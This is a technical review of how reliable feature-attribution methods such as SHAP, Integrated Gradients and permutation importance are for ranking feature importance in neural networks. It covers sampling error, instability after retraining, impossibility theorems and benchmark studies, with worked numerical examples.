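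Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because we can change the slope at $x_0$ by altering the function in a tiny region without changing its values on the sample. They become informative if we know limits on how large the slope is and how fast it can change. For example, if we know that the slope of $3t - 2t^2$ changes by at most 4 per unit, then a slope of 0.2 at $t = 0.7$ guarantees that the function rises for any increase in $t$ smaller than 0.1. Without that limit, we couldn't infer from the slope how the function responds to an increase of any particular size.

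Marginal SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its scores at $x_0$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep tree can give each sampled point its own tiny region that avoids those values, so its predictions on the sample can be anything while the scores stay the same. If the depth is at most $K$, the tree has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so its predictions on a large enough sample can no longer be arbitrary, and SHAP becomes informative.

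Günther and colleagues consider explanations reasonable for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. They object to relying on explanations in high-stakes decisions without knowing any limit on the model's complexity. Their definition is also strict, because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. A doctor who knows that a network has given smooth predictions for thousands of similar patients may reasonably expect it to do so again, even though the theorem allows exceptions.

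### From single scores to a global ranking

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any way of reading the scores of one prediction fails for some models, though not necessarily for all. In a linear model, for example, dividing a feature's IG score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives its exact weight. Their theorem doesn't cover global rankings, which combine scores from many inputs. Another impossibility theorem does concern rankings, but it is about whether they stay the same after retraining when features are collinear.

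Scores from several inputs can give information about a feature's effect that a single score doesn't. At $t = 0.5$, IG gives 0.5 for the function $t$ and 1 for $3t - 2t^2$, so a second input is enough to distinguish them. For a sum of one-feature functions, plotting each feature's scores against its values shows the shape of its function, including where it rises and falls, provided the function is reasonably smooth between the plotted points. Günther and colleagues prove that if individual explanations are uninformative, any finite number of them is too, because a complex enough model can behave arbitrarily between the explained inputs.

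Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, studied a common use of global rankings, which is to drop the features with the smallest mean absolute SHAP values. They found that even a value of exactly zero doesn't make this safe. A small example shows why. Suppose the data contain four equally common points, $(-1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the model is

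$$f = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2).$$

Marginal SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of zero at all four points, even though changing only $x_1$, from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, raises the output from −1 to 1. The SHAP calculation also includes outputs for feature combinations that never occur, such as −3 at $(1, 1)$, and these cancel the real effect of $x_1$.

The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before calculating the SHAP values, so that the average includes the artificial combinations. In the example, this raises the mean absolute score of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that after this step, a small mean absolute score means that removing the feature has little effect on the model's output. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, however poorly it approximates the exact SHAP values. The guarantee justifies dropping the lowest-ranked features, but it doesn't establish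 the order of the rest.

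## Does the ranking survive a second run or a retrained model?

An importance ranking can change between two runs because the software estimates the scores from a random sample, the input changes slightly, or someone retrains the network with another random seed, which determines its starting weights. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the effect of sampling from that of retraining. If the network stays the same, differences between scores for the same input are estimation errors. After retraining, the different scores may both be correct, because two networks can predict equally well while relying on different features.

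### Testing whether the top feature really comes first

Shapley sampling, the simplest way to estimate SHAP scores, draws random groups of features and averages how much the expected output changes when a feature is added. The estimates are right on average, and their typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Kernel SHAP's error is also almost entirely random. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explained one census-income prediction 250 times and found virtually no bias. IG has no sampling error unless it draws its baselines at random.

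Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether a sample is large enough to trust the order. Let $x_1$ be the highest estimated score, $x_j$ the score of a competitor, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_j$ their standard errors. The p-value for this pair is

$$p_{1j} = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((x_1 - \bar\mu)/\bar\sigma\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((\bar\eta - \bar\mu)/\bar\sigma\big)}, \qquad \bar\mu = \frac{\sigma_j^2 x_1 + \sigma_1^2 x_j}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^4}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_j^2},$$

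where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\bar\eta$ is the larger of $\bar\mu$ and the highest score among the remaining features.

Suppose the top two features score 0.50 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.04, and the rest score far lower. The numerator is about 0.038, the p-value from an ordinary one-sided test. The denominator is 1/2, so the p-value doubles to 0.077. We need the doubling because we chose the leader after seeing the scores, and if the two features were equally important, either could have come out ahead by chance.

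The top-ranked feature passes if its p-value against every other feature is at most $\alpha$, the error rate we accept. In the example it passes at 10% but not at 5%. The procedure then tests the second feature against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. If $K$ features pass, the order of the top $K$ is correct with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. A second procedure tests only whether the top $K$ contains the right features, in any order.

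The guarantee assumes that the estimates are unbiased, independent and normally distributed, with known standard errors. Kernel SHAP estimates all its scores from the same samples, so the scores aren't independent. The tests still kept to their error rates in the experiments.

Those experiments used neural networks trained on five tabular datasets: census income, bank marketing, German credit and two on breast cancer. For 30 inputs from each dataset, Goldwasser and Hooker ran Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP 50 times. They treated the most common ranking for each input as the true one. At $\alpha = 5\%$, no input had a wrongly verified ranking or top-five set in more than 4% of runs. Runs in which nothing passed counted as error-free, so a low error rate doesn't mean most rankings passed. On the German credit data, even the top feature failed the test at 5% for more than a quarter of the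 inputs.

The remedy is to draw more samples. If the scores of 0.50 and 0.40 came from 100 samples each, about 123 each should be enough to separate them at the 5% level. But testing after every batch and stopping at the first pass would raise the error rate, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithm StableSHAP therefore discards the old samples for the two features and draws new ones. It concentrates sampling on features with close scores. For one person in the census data, it used only the initial 100 samples for marital status, whose score was well above the others. A similar method for LIME also stayed within its error rates, but could not verify the order of the top five features on two of the five datasets.

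### SHAP scores for disconnected pixels

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) tested SHAP on networks that recognize MNIST digits. In these networks, each unit either fires or stays silent at each time step, and every weight is 0 or 1 (in some versions −1, 0 or 1). A pixel can't affect the output if all its weights to the hidden layer are zero. Yet on average, this was true of 47% of the pixels that SHAP scored beyond a chosen threshold.

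Exact marginal SHAP gives such a pixel a score of zero, so estimation error is the likely cause. The 47% is the mean of three results, which fall as the sample grows, from 57% with 10,000 samples to 46% with 100,000 and 37% with a million.

Shapley sampling can't give an unused feature a nonzero score if the network always gives the same output for the same input, because each change it averages for that feature is exactly zero. Kernel SHAP can, because it fits the scores by regression on a sample of feature groups. It chooses scores so that those in each group add up as closely as possible to $v$, the expected output when only those features are known. For example, suppose the model computes $x_1x_2$ and ignores a third feature, and we explain its output at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline. The exact scores are $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. If the sample contains only single-feature groups, $v$ is 0 for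 each, but the three scores must still add up to 1, so the best fit gives every feature 1/3, including the unused one. If the sample contains every possible group, the regression returns the exact scores.

However, sampling error should fall faster than Kar and colleagues' figures do. Taking 100 times as many samples cuts it to about a tenth. If normally distributed noise pushed half of the disconnected pixels past the threshold at 10,000 samples, the threshold would be 0.67 standard deviations from zero. At a million samples, it would be 6.7 standard deviations from zero, and almost no disconnected pixels would pass. Sampling error alone could explain the slow decline only if the threshold was tiny compared with the noise. Kar and colleagues don't report the threshold or name the SHAP algorithm, so the explanation remains uncertain.

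Kernel SHAP doesn't use conditional SHAP by default, so correlation between pixels probably doesn't explain the result. The cause may be that some of the networks convert brightness into random spikes, so the same image can give different outputs. Even Shapley sampling would then record changes that the pixel didn't cause. Repeating the calculation with new seeds would help test this, because a disconnected pixel's random errors average out to zero and a systematic error doesn't. Until then, the result is a good reason to distrust small estimated scores, but it isn't evidence against the exact ones.

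### Small changes to the input

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to an image can rearrange its attribution map while the predicted class stays the same. IG has this problem even for a function as simple as $\min(x_1, x_2)$. With a zero baseline, it gives $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1, 1.01)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(1.01, 1)$, so the ranking reverses although the output is 1 both times. Shapley values with the same baseline are $(1/2, 1/2)$ at both inputs.

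*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures this sensitivity as $1/(1 + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the scores before and after a small random change. It reports widespread instability in popular methods, including SHAP and IG. With ordinary distance, though, the measure depends on the units of the output. The reversal above gives 0.41, but dividing the output by 100 raises that to 0.99. Using a distance between rankings instead of scores avoids this problem. Even then, a high value doesn't show that a ranking is right, since a method that always returned the same scores would get a perfect 1.

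### Why no ranking can suit every retrained model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. Their definitions are:

- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
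- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other. This has nothing to do with the completeness of IG and SHAP scores.

The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, $j$ scores higher than $k$ in some model $f$ and lower in another model $f'$. Researchers call this the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

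A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for $f'$. But $k$ has the higher score under $f'$, so a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

Under these definitions, the conflict arises even without completeness. Faithfulness to $f$ requires ranking $j$ above $k$, and faithfulness to $f'$ requires the opposite, so no single ranking can be faithful to both, and a tie is faithful to neither. Caraker and colleagues recommend ties, which makes sense only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking never contradicts a model's order but may leave a pair undecided. Under that definition, the conflict arises only if the ranking must also be complete.

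Collinearity doesn't appear in the proof either, only in the argument for the Rashomon property. That argument depends on the assumption that swapping the two features would leave the data's distribution unchanged, including their relation to the outcome. Swapping their connections in a trained network then gives an equally accurate network with the two importance scores exchanged. This also works for independent features with equal effects, but not for correlated features with unequal effects. In a set of real loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs, one with a correlation of 0.86, and none changed order after retraining.

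Whether two features keep their order after retraining depends on the gap in their importance relative to how much that gap varies between models. If the gap has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the flip rate, meaning the share of models with the less common order, is about $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$. For a mean gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 31%. Correlation between the features makes flips more likely because models can rely more on one and less on the other without losing accuracy, which increases $\sigma$.

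### How often rankings change after retraining

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features.

The survey used only XGBoost, which builds models from decision trees, so it doesn't show how common the problem is for neural networks. The 68% also includes cases where the only unstable pair is at the bottom of the ranking. The paper calls this figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss real instability, but 20 models can also overstate it. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of exceeding the limit. With 20 such pairs, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 79% if the pairs are independent.

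The neural-network evidence comes from one breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, which make 435 pairs. To separate retraining from sampling error, Caraker and colleagues also explained one fixed network 20 times with different background data:

| What changed | Pairs with a flip rate above 10% |
|---|---|
| Background data, 200 examples, one network | 4% |
| Background data, 50 examples, one network | 11% |
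| Network, 20 seeds | 87% |
| XGBoost model, 50 seeds | 37% |

Sampling error therefore can't explain most of the changes. However, changing the seed in the main experiments also changed the split between training and test data. For XGBoost, keeping the split fixed reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%, so the figure for networks may be too high as well.

Other networks give more stable rankings. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.909 between SHAP rankings from networks retrained on elite football data. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), which ranks 351 biological molecules, even the best-ranked molecules sometimes fell towards the middle, and some that usually ranked low occasionally came near the top.

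The rank correlation can be high even when adjacent features change places. If ten features swap in pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on, the correlation is still 0.94. Anyone who will act on the top feature should also report how often it stays on top.

### Averaging scores and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues suggest training several models and averaging each feature's global importance across them. On simulated data with correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the data used to compute a single model's SHAP scores made no difference, because it leaves the model unchanged.

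To keep the chance of a reversed order at 5%, the number of models $M$ has to be at least

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

This means 11 models if the gap is half a standard deviation, but about 120 if it is 0.15 standard deviations. Perimeter and area, two measurements of tumour size in the breast-cancer data, are that close. Their flip rate was 45% for single models and still 30% for averages of 25. The paper reports a flip rate of zero for averages of 50, but there were only 50 models, so there was only one such average.

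Two equally important features will almost never have exactly equal averages, so we need a rule for when to call a tie. For each pair, we can divide the mean gap by its standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, and report a tie if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96. The features in a tie may still differ in importance, but we can't tell from these models which one ranks higher.

Averaging suits a scientist who wants a finding that doesn't depend on the seed, but it is less suitable for explaining one deployed model's decisions. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 43% of 6,602 refused loan applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 XGBoost models the lender used. That is a good argument against leaving the choice of model to chance, but an applicant is entitled to the reason that applied in the model that refused them, and an average over all 25 models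 may not give it.

### Explaining one ensemble

Another option is to average the models' predictions and explain the resulting ensemble. If the lender also uses the ensemble for its decisions, the ranking describes the model that makes them. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that explaining the ensemble can also give more accurate scores. The paper covers SAGE and LOCO (leave one covariate out), which retrains a model without a feature and measures how much the error rises.

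Averaging predictions can cancel errors that averaging scores leaves in place. Suppose two models predict 8 and 12 when the true value is 10. Each has a squared error of 4, so their average error is 4, but their average prediction is exactly right. For LOCO with squared error, Paillard and colleagues find that explaining an ensemble of $B$ models multiplies the main error in the importance score by

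$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{B},$$

compared with averaging the models' scores, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' predictions. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 reduce this error to 55%. In tests on three simulated datasets with 512 examples each, explaining an ensemble of neural networks gave more accurate LOCO scores than averaging and separated relevant from irrelevant features better.

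IG and SHAP are linear in the model, so for a single prediction, averaging the networks' signed scores gives the same result as explaining the ensemble, as long as the baseline or background data are the same. The two approaches can differ in a global ranking, which uses absolute values. If two networks give a feature scores of 1 and −1 for the same example, averaging the absolute values gives 1, while the ensemble's score is 0. Explaining the ensemble therefore lowers the rank of features whose effects differ in sign across the networks.

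### The same problems in permutation importance

Permutation importance also has sampling error, from the random shuffle and from the limited number of test examples. Goldwasser and Hooker's test applies here because the score is an average of changes in loss over examples. A small change to one input barely affects the score, since the average includes many inputs. If the network's output isn't random, a disconnected pixel always scores exactly zero, because shuffling it doesn't change any prediction.

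Retraining is a bigger problem. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on any property specific to SHAP, so it also applies to permutation importance. For XGBoost models on the breast-cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that 91% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10% under permutation importance, compared with 41% under SHAP. One likely reason is that shuffling one of several correlated features may barely raise the error, which leaves many scores close to zero and to each other.

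Explaining an ensemble helps less with permutation importance than with LOCO, because permutation importance uses the same model before and after the shuffle, so the main error cancels. Paillard and colleagues' theory predicts little difference between explaining the ensemble and averaging the individual models' scores. Either approach requires several trained models. Repeating the shuffle 30 times on one model, as in the study of cooperation experiments, reduces the noise from shuffling but can't show whether the ranking would survive retraining.

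## How do the methods score when the important features are known?

A ranking can stay the same across repeated runs and retraining and still be wrong. To check it, we need a case where we already know which features matter. Researchers can create one by planting a feature that a network must use to do well, or by setting a network's weights by hand. They can also remove the top-ranked features, retrain the network, and measure how far accuracy falls.

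Planting a feature proves that the network uses it, but the network may also use other features. Setting the weights by hand determines exactly which features the network uses, though such a network may not behave like a trained one. Removing features and retraining works on ordinary data, but it measures how useful the features are to the new network rather than to the one we want to explain.

### Planting a feature

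Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, altered photographs of birds so that only the alteration could predict the label. They first reassigned the labels, keeping each one with probability $r$ and otherwise swapping it for the other species. A network that relies only on the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% at $r = 0.5$. Next, they changed the images with one of the two new labels by adding a watermark, blur or pixel noise, or shifting the brightness or hue. A network with high accuracy on new images must have used the change.

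They measured the share of the attribution that falls in the altered region $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. The region also counts in unaltered images, because a missing watermark is evidence for the other label.

Of 100 ResNet-34 networks trained at $r = 0.5$, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of the five methods tested on them, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. On average, it assigned 69% of the attribution to a region covering 40% of the image, so it scored pixels inside the region about 3.3 times as highly as pixels outside. Random scores would assign 40% to the region. The study did not include IG.

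SHAP's success depended on the kind of alteration. It gave watermarks a steadily larger share of its attribution as the network learned to use them, but also when the lettering was larger. SHAP was therefore weakest on faint artifacts, which people most need help finding. The methods also often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

Zhou and colleagues expected a share close to 100%, which may be too strict. Suppose a network computes $10w + 4b$, where $w$ is 1 or −1 depending on the watermark and $b$ is 1 or −1 depending on the bird. The output always has the same sign as $w$, so the network is always right. But $b$ also affects the output, so a correct attribution gives it 4/14, or 29%, of the total. Some of the 31% that SHAP placed outside the region may likewise be correct.

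Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned method before explaining a real model, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the method identifies it.

### Can people spot a faulty network?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, deliberately created faulty networks. For one, they placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly when shown them alone. On 190 images, they compared each method's map with an ideal map that assigns all importance to the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.70 for IG, 0.62 for the gradient and 0.58 for Kernel SHAP, compared with almost zero for random noise. They concluded that attributions can reveal this fault.

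Zhou and colleagues dispute the ideal map. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, or both. A correct map could therefore include the animal.

Attributions were less useful for other faults. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, an image's map looked much the same whether the network had learned it with the right label or the wrong one, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99. The researchers also ran pictures of clothing through networks trained on digits, animals or ImageNet photographs. The IG maps still looked like those from a network trained on clothing, with an SSIM of about 0.7, but the rank correlation was almost zero, so comparing the rankings would have exposed a mismatch that was hard to see by eye.

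The study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and the attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings were:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
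| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With IG maps, the median was the same for the normal network and the one that relied on backgrounds. Participants rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They might have relied more on the maps in a task where they couldn't judge the predictions.

In these tests, the researchers knew what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who don't know which misleading signal the network has learned. The explanations they tested were ineffective at detecting the signal, especially when it was hard to see, as with a blurred background. Feature attributions also wrongly indicated that some networks relied on a misleading signal.

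*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a partial reply, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown signals. It compares explanations from networks that learned a signal with those from networks that didn't. However, an auditor usually has only one network, and a person looking at one set of maps might not notice anything wrong even if the two sets differ measurably.

### Setting the weights by hand

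Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, argue that designing the data isn't enough to establish which features a network uses. They trained a network on images in which objects at the edge and in the centre were both meant to matter. It reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A test that assumed the network used both would have failed a method that correctly ignored the centre.

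They therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network finds the most common colour among several patches by counting pixels. To recognize a whole number $N$, it combines ReLUs:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 only when $x = N$. A pixel matches a colour when its red, green and blue values all match. To test this, the network adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. Later layers count the matches. Every pixel in the patches matters equally, and background pixels don't matter.

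A method passed if its $F_1$ score was at least 0.5. This score combines precision, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, with recall, how fully the attribution covers those pixels. IG passed when its baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed with the common default of black, although the two colours are hard to tell apart by eye. With a black baseline, the background pixels differ from the baseline, so they can receive attribution.

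Deep SHAP, the fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed when the test ignored signs. It failed when the test used only positive or only negative contributions, because it gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colours. This supports using the size of its scores to find relevant pixels, but not using the signs to tell whether those pixels raise or lower the prediction.

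The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, about the size of a small trained network, but its colour detector is unusually sharp. On the straight path from the background to the orange (255, 127, 0), it responds only in the last 0.3%. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, so a method could fail here and still work on them. Zhang and colleagues present their test as a way to find failures, not as proof that a method works on every network.

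### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), a test for ordinary data. The test uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every image, removes the top fraction, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, their unfamiliarity can't cause the fall. The researchers trained five networks for each method and fraction to average out the randomness of training.

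According to a summary in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021), several methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than random rankings. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that IG and Deep SHAP also did badly in a later ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels that they ranked highest were gone. Grad-CAM's ranking did much better.

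Another possible explanation for these results is the smoothness of the maps. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a new network can often fill in scattered gaps, but it can't fill in a whole missing patch. Methods with smooth maps remove patches, while IG and Deep SHAP tend to remove scattered pixels. The CIFAR-10 study, which proposed a competing method, found that smoothing that method's maps improved its result to about the level of Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR favours blurry maps.

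Redundant features can make ROAR's scores misleading on tabular data too. If a network uses $x_1$ but $x_2$ is equally good, a new network trained without $x_1$ can switch to $x_2$ and be just as accurate. ROAR then counts the correct ranking as a failure. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR reflects which features are important in the dataset more than which ones the original model uses. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the missing pixels can also reveal the class. If a perfect attribution selects exactly the pixels of a handwritten 3, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 3.

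Shah and colleagues changed the test to compare the two ends of a ranking:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with only the top } k \text{ kept} - \text{accuracy with only the bottom } k \text{ kept}.$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. The plain gradient scored above zero for a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, but often did no better than random on Fashion MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it scored below zero whenever $k$ was under 40%, so the pixels it ranked lowest were more useful than those it ranked highest. The gradient can therefore rank features badly even though it passes the randomization tests.

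To find out why, Shah and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other. The digit could be in either half. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions, but the gradient highlighted both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradient highlighted only the digit.

The gradient had therefore marked places where a digit could have appeared. Something similar happens with $f = x_1 + x_2$ if each example has a signal in only one feature and zero in the other. At $(1, 0)$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$, although only $x_1$ contributes to the output. The gradient correctly shows that a signal in $x_2$ would change the prediction, but it doesn't show what produced this one. IG with a zero baseline gives $(1, 0)$. It might not do as well on the two-part images, because the meaningless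 pattern also differs from the baseline.

Shah and colleagues proved that this leakage can occur in very wide networks with one hidden layer. It was mostly absent in networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. The study's main experiments cover only the plain gradient, so they don't show how IG or SHAP would score on DiffROAR.

### The evaluation measures disagree

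Many studies skip the retraining and measure how the original network's output changes as they remove pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether such measures rank attribution methods consistently from image to image. They calculated Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 when the rankings are the same for every image and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The highest value was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often require. The method that ranks first on average may therefore not be the best one for a new image.

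Even a consistent measure can be wrong. Because Zhang and colleagues knew which pixels their network used, they could compare the order in which each measure ranked the attribution methods with the true order. They did this for the basic network and for a version that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The rank correlations were:

| Measure | Basic network | Unpredictable on unfamiliar colours |
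|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add the top-ranked pixels first | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion: remove the top-ranked pixels first | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N: compare the scores of removed pixels with the change in output | 0.81 | 0.65 |

In the second version, the order given by insertion was almost unrelated to the true order. This is a reason to be cautious about the insertion and deletion results for variants of IG, because those tests also show networks unfamiliar images.

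### Suppressor variables

Even when we know exactly how a model works, people can disagree about which features should score highly. For example, a suppressor variable carries no information about the target by itself but improves predictions when combined with other features.

Suppose a laboratory machine measures a patient's true level $y$ of some substance plus an error $d$, because the machine drifts during the day. The laboratory also measures the drift separately with a blank sample. The features are

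$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $y$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ gives $y$ exactly. With $x_2$ alone, the squared error is 1, no better than always guessing the average. The best linear prediction from $x_1$ alone has an error of 0.5, and adding $x_2$ reduces it to zero.

For a patient with $y = 1$ on a day when $d = -2$, the features are $(-1, -2)$. Marginal SHAP and IG with a zero baseline both give $(-1, 2)$, so the suppressor ranks first. Conditional SHAP also ranks the suppressor first, with scores of $(0.25, 0.75)$. Over all patients, the mean absolute marginal scores are about 1.13 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$.

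Haufe and colleagues had drawn attention to this problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) worked out what popular methods do in a two-feature classification problem of this kind and found that most give the suppressor a nonzero score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had found the same in simulations for SHAP, LIME, LRP and permutation importance, among others.

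*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods that assign importance to suppressors can't answer causal questions. Changing a suppressor changes the model's output but may not affect the real target. In the example, recalibrating the machine doesn't improve anyone's health. A high score for a sensitive attribute can also be misleading, because the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from other features.

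But the scores correctly describe the model. An engineer needs to know that $f$ depends on the drift measurement, $x_2$, because a fault in it would spoil every prediction. A scientist looking for features associated with the disease, however, should exclude $x_2$, because its correlation with $y$ is zero. A benchmark that counts credit to suppressors as an error therefore tests whether a method finds features associated with $y$, not whether it describes the model. The 2021 study acknowledges that the effect of suppressors on explanations is hard to estimate in practice, and recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

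### Favourable results on simulated tables

Some of the best results for SHAP come from simulations by Koenen and Wright, who trained networks on tables in which each feature had a known, separate effect on the outcome. In one experiment, 12 features had weak, medium or strong effects. Across 200 networks, scores from Shapley-based methods, and from IG with the mean as its baseline, correlated strongly with the true effects. The Shapley-based methods tended to do better on weak and medium effects. For continuous features, the plain gradient's correlations varied around zero, because it measures a slope and not a contribution.

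Another experiment tested how well the methods could pick out the important features, the 10 out of 20 that affected the outcome. For each test example, the researchers took the 10 features with the largest scores and counted how many were important. Random guessing would get half right on average. Over 500 repetitions, Shapley-based methods were the most reliable, particularly a version of Deep SHAP. The gradient was nearly perfect for linear effects and categorical features, but Deep SHAP did better for nonlinear effects when training data was plentiful.

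IG with a mean baseline did much worse at this task, although its scores had matched the true effects almost as well as SHAP's. Koenen and Wright suggest that a single baseline disturbs the ranking, or that averaging over many baselines gives unimportant features scores closer to zero.

They also warn against judging which feature is more important by the size of the scores within one prediction. In the earlier example, $x_1^2x_2$ with uniform data, SHAP ranks $x_2$ first at $(0.6, 1)$ because $x_1^2$ is close to its average there, even though $x_1$ has the larger mean absolute score over the whole dataset.

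The simulations had no correlated features and no interactions, so they left out the main causes of SHAP's misleading rankings. The results support using SHAP to separate relevant from irrelevant features when effects are roughly additive and the features are nearly independent.

### Comparing scores with a network's exact weights

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) derives what it calls ground-truth contributions from the trained network itself. A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that switch on the same ReLUs. The paper's method, RENTT, converts the network into a decision tree that finds an input's region and applies that region's linear formula, giving the same predictions as the network. Each feature's contribution is its weight in the formula multiplied by its value.

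RENTT's weights are exact, but its contributions are only one of several ways to measure how much a feature contributes. Within a region, the weight is the gradient, so the contribution is gradient times input. This implicitly uses zero as the reference, while SHAP uses the average prediction, so a disagreement with RENTT doesn't prove that SHAP is wrong.

For global rankings, Monke and colleagues also used Krippendorff's $\alpha$ to compare RENTT with two Shapley-based methods, SAGE and Shapley effects. Shapley effects measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. The two Shapley-based rankings agreed almost perfectly on all eight datasets, with an $\alpha$ of at least 0.96. SAGE's agreement with RENTT was between 0.77 and 1 on five datasets, but only 0.11 for California house prices, 0.005 for car ratings and −0.44 for forest types.

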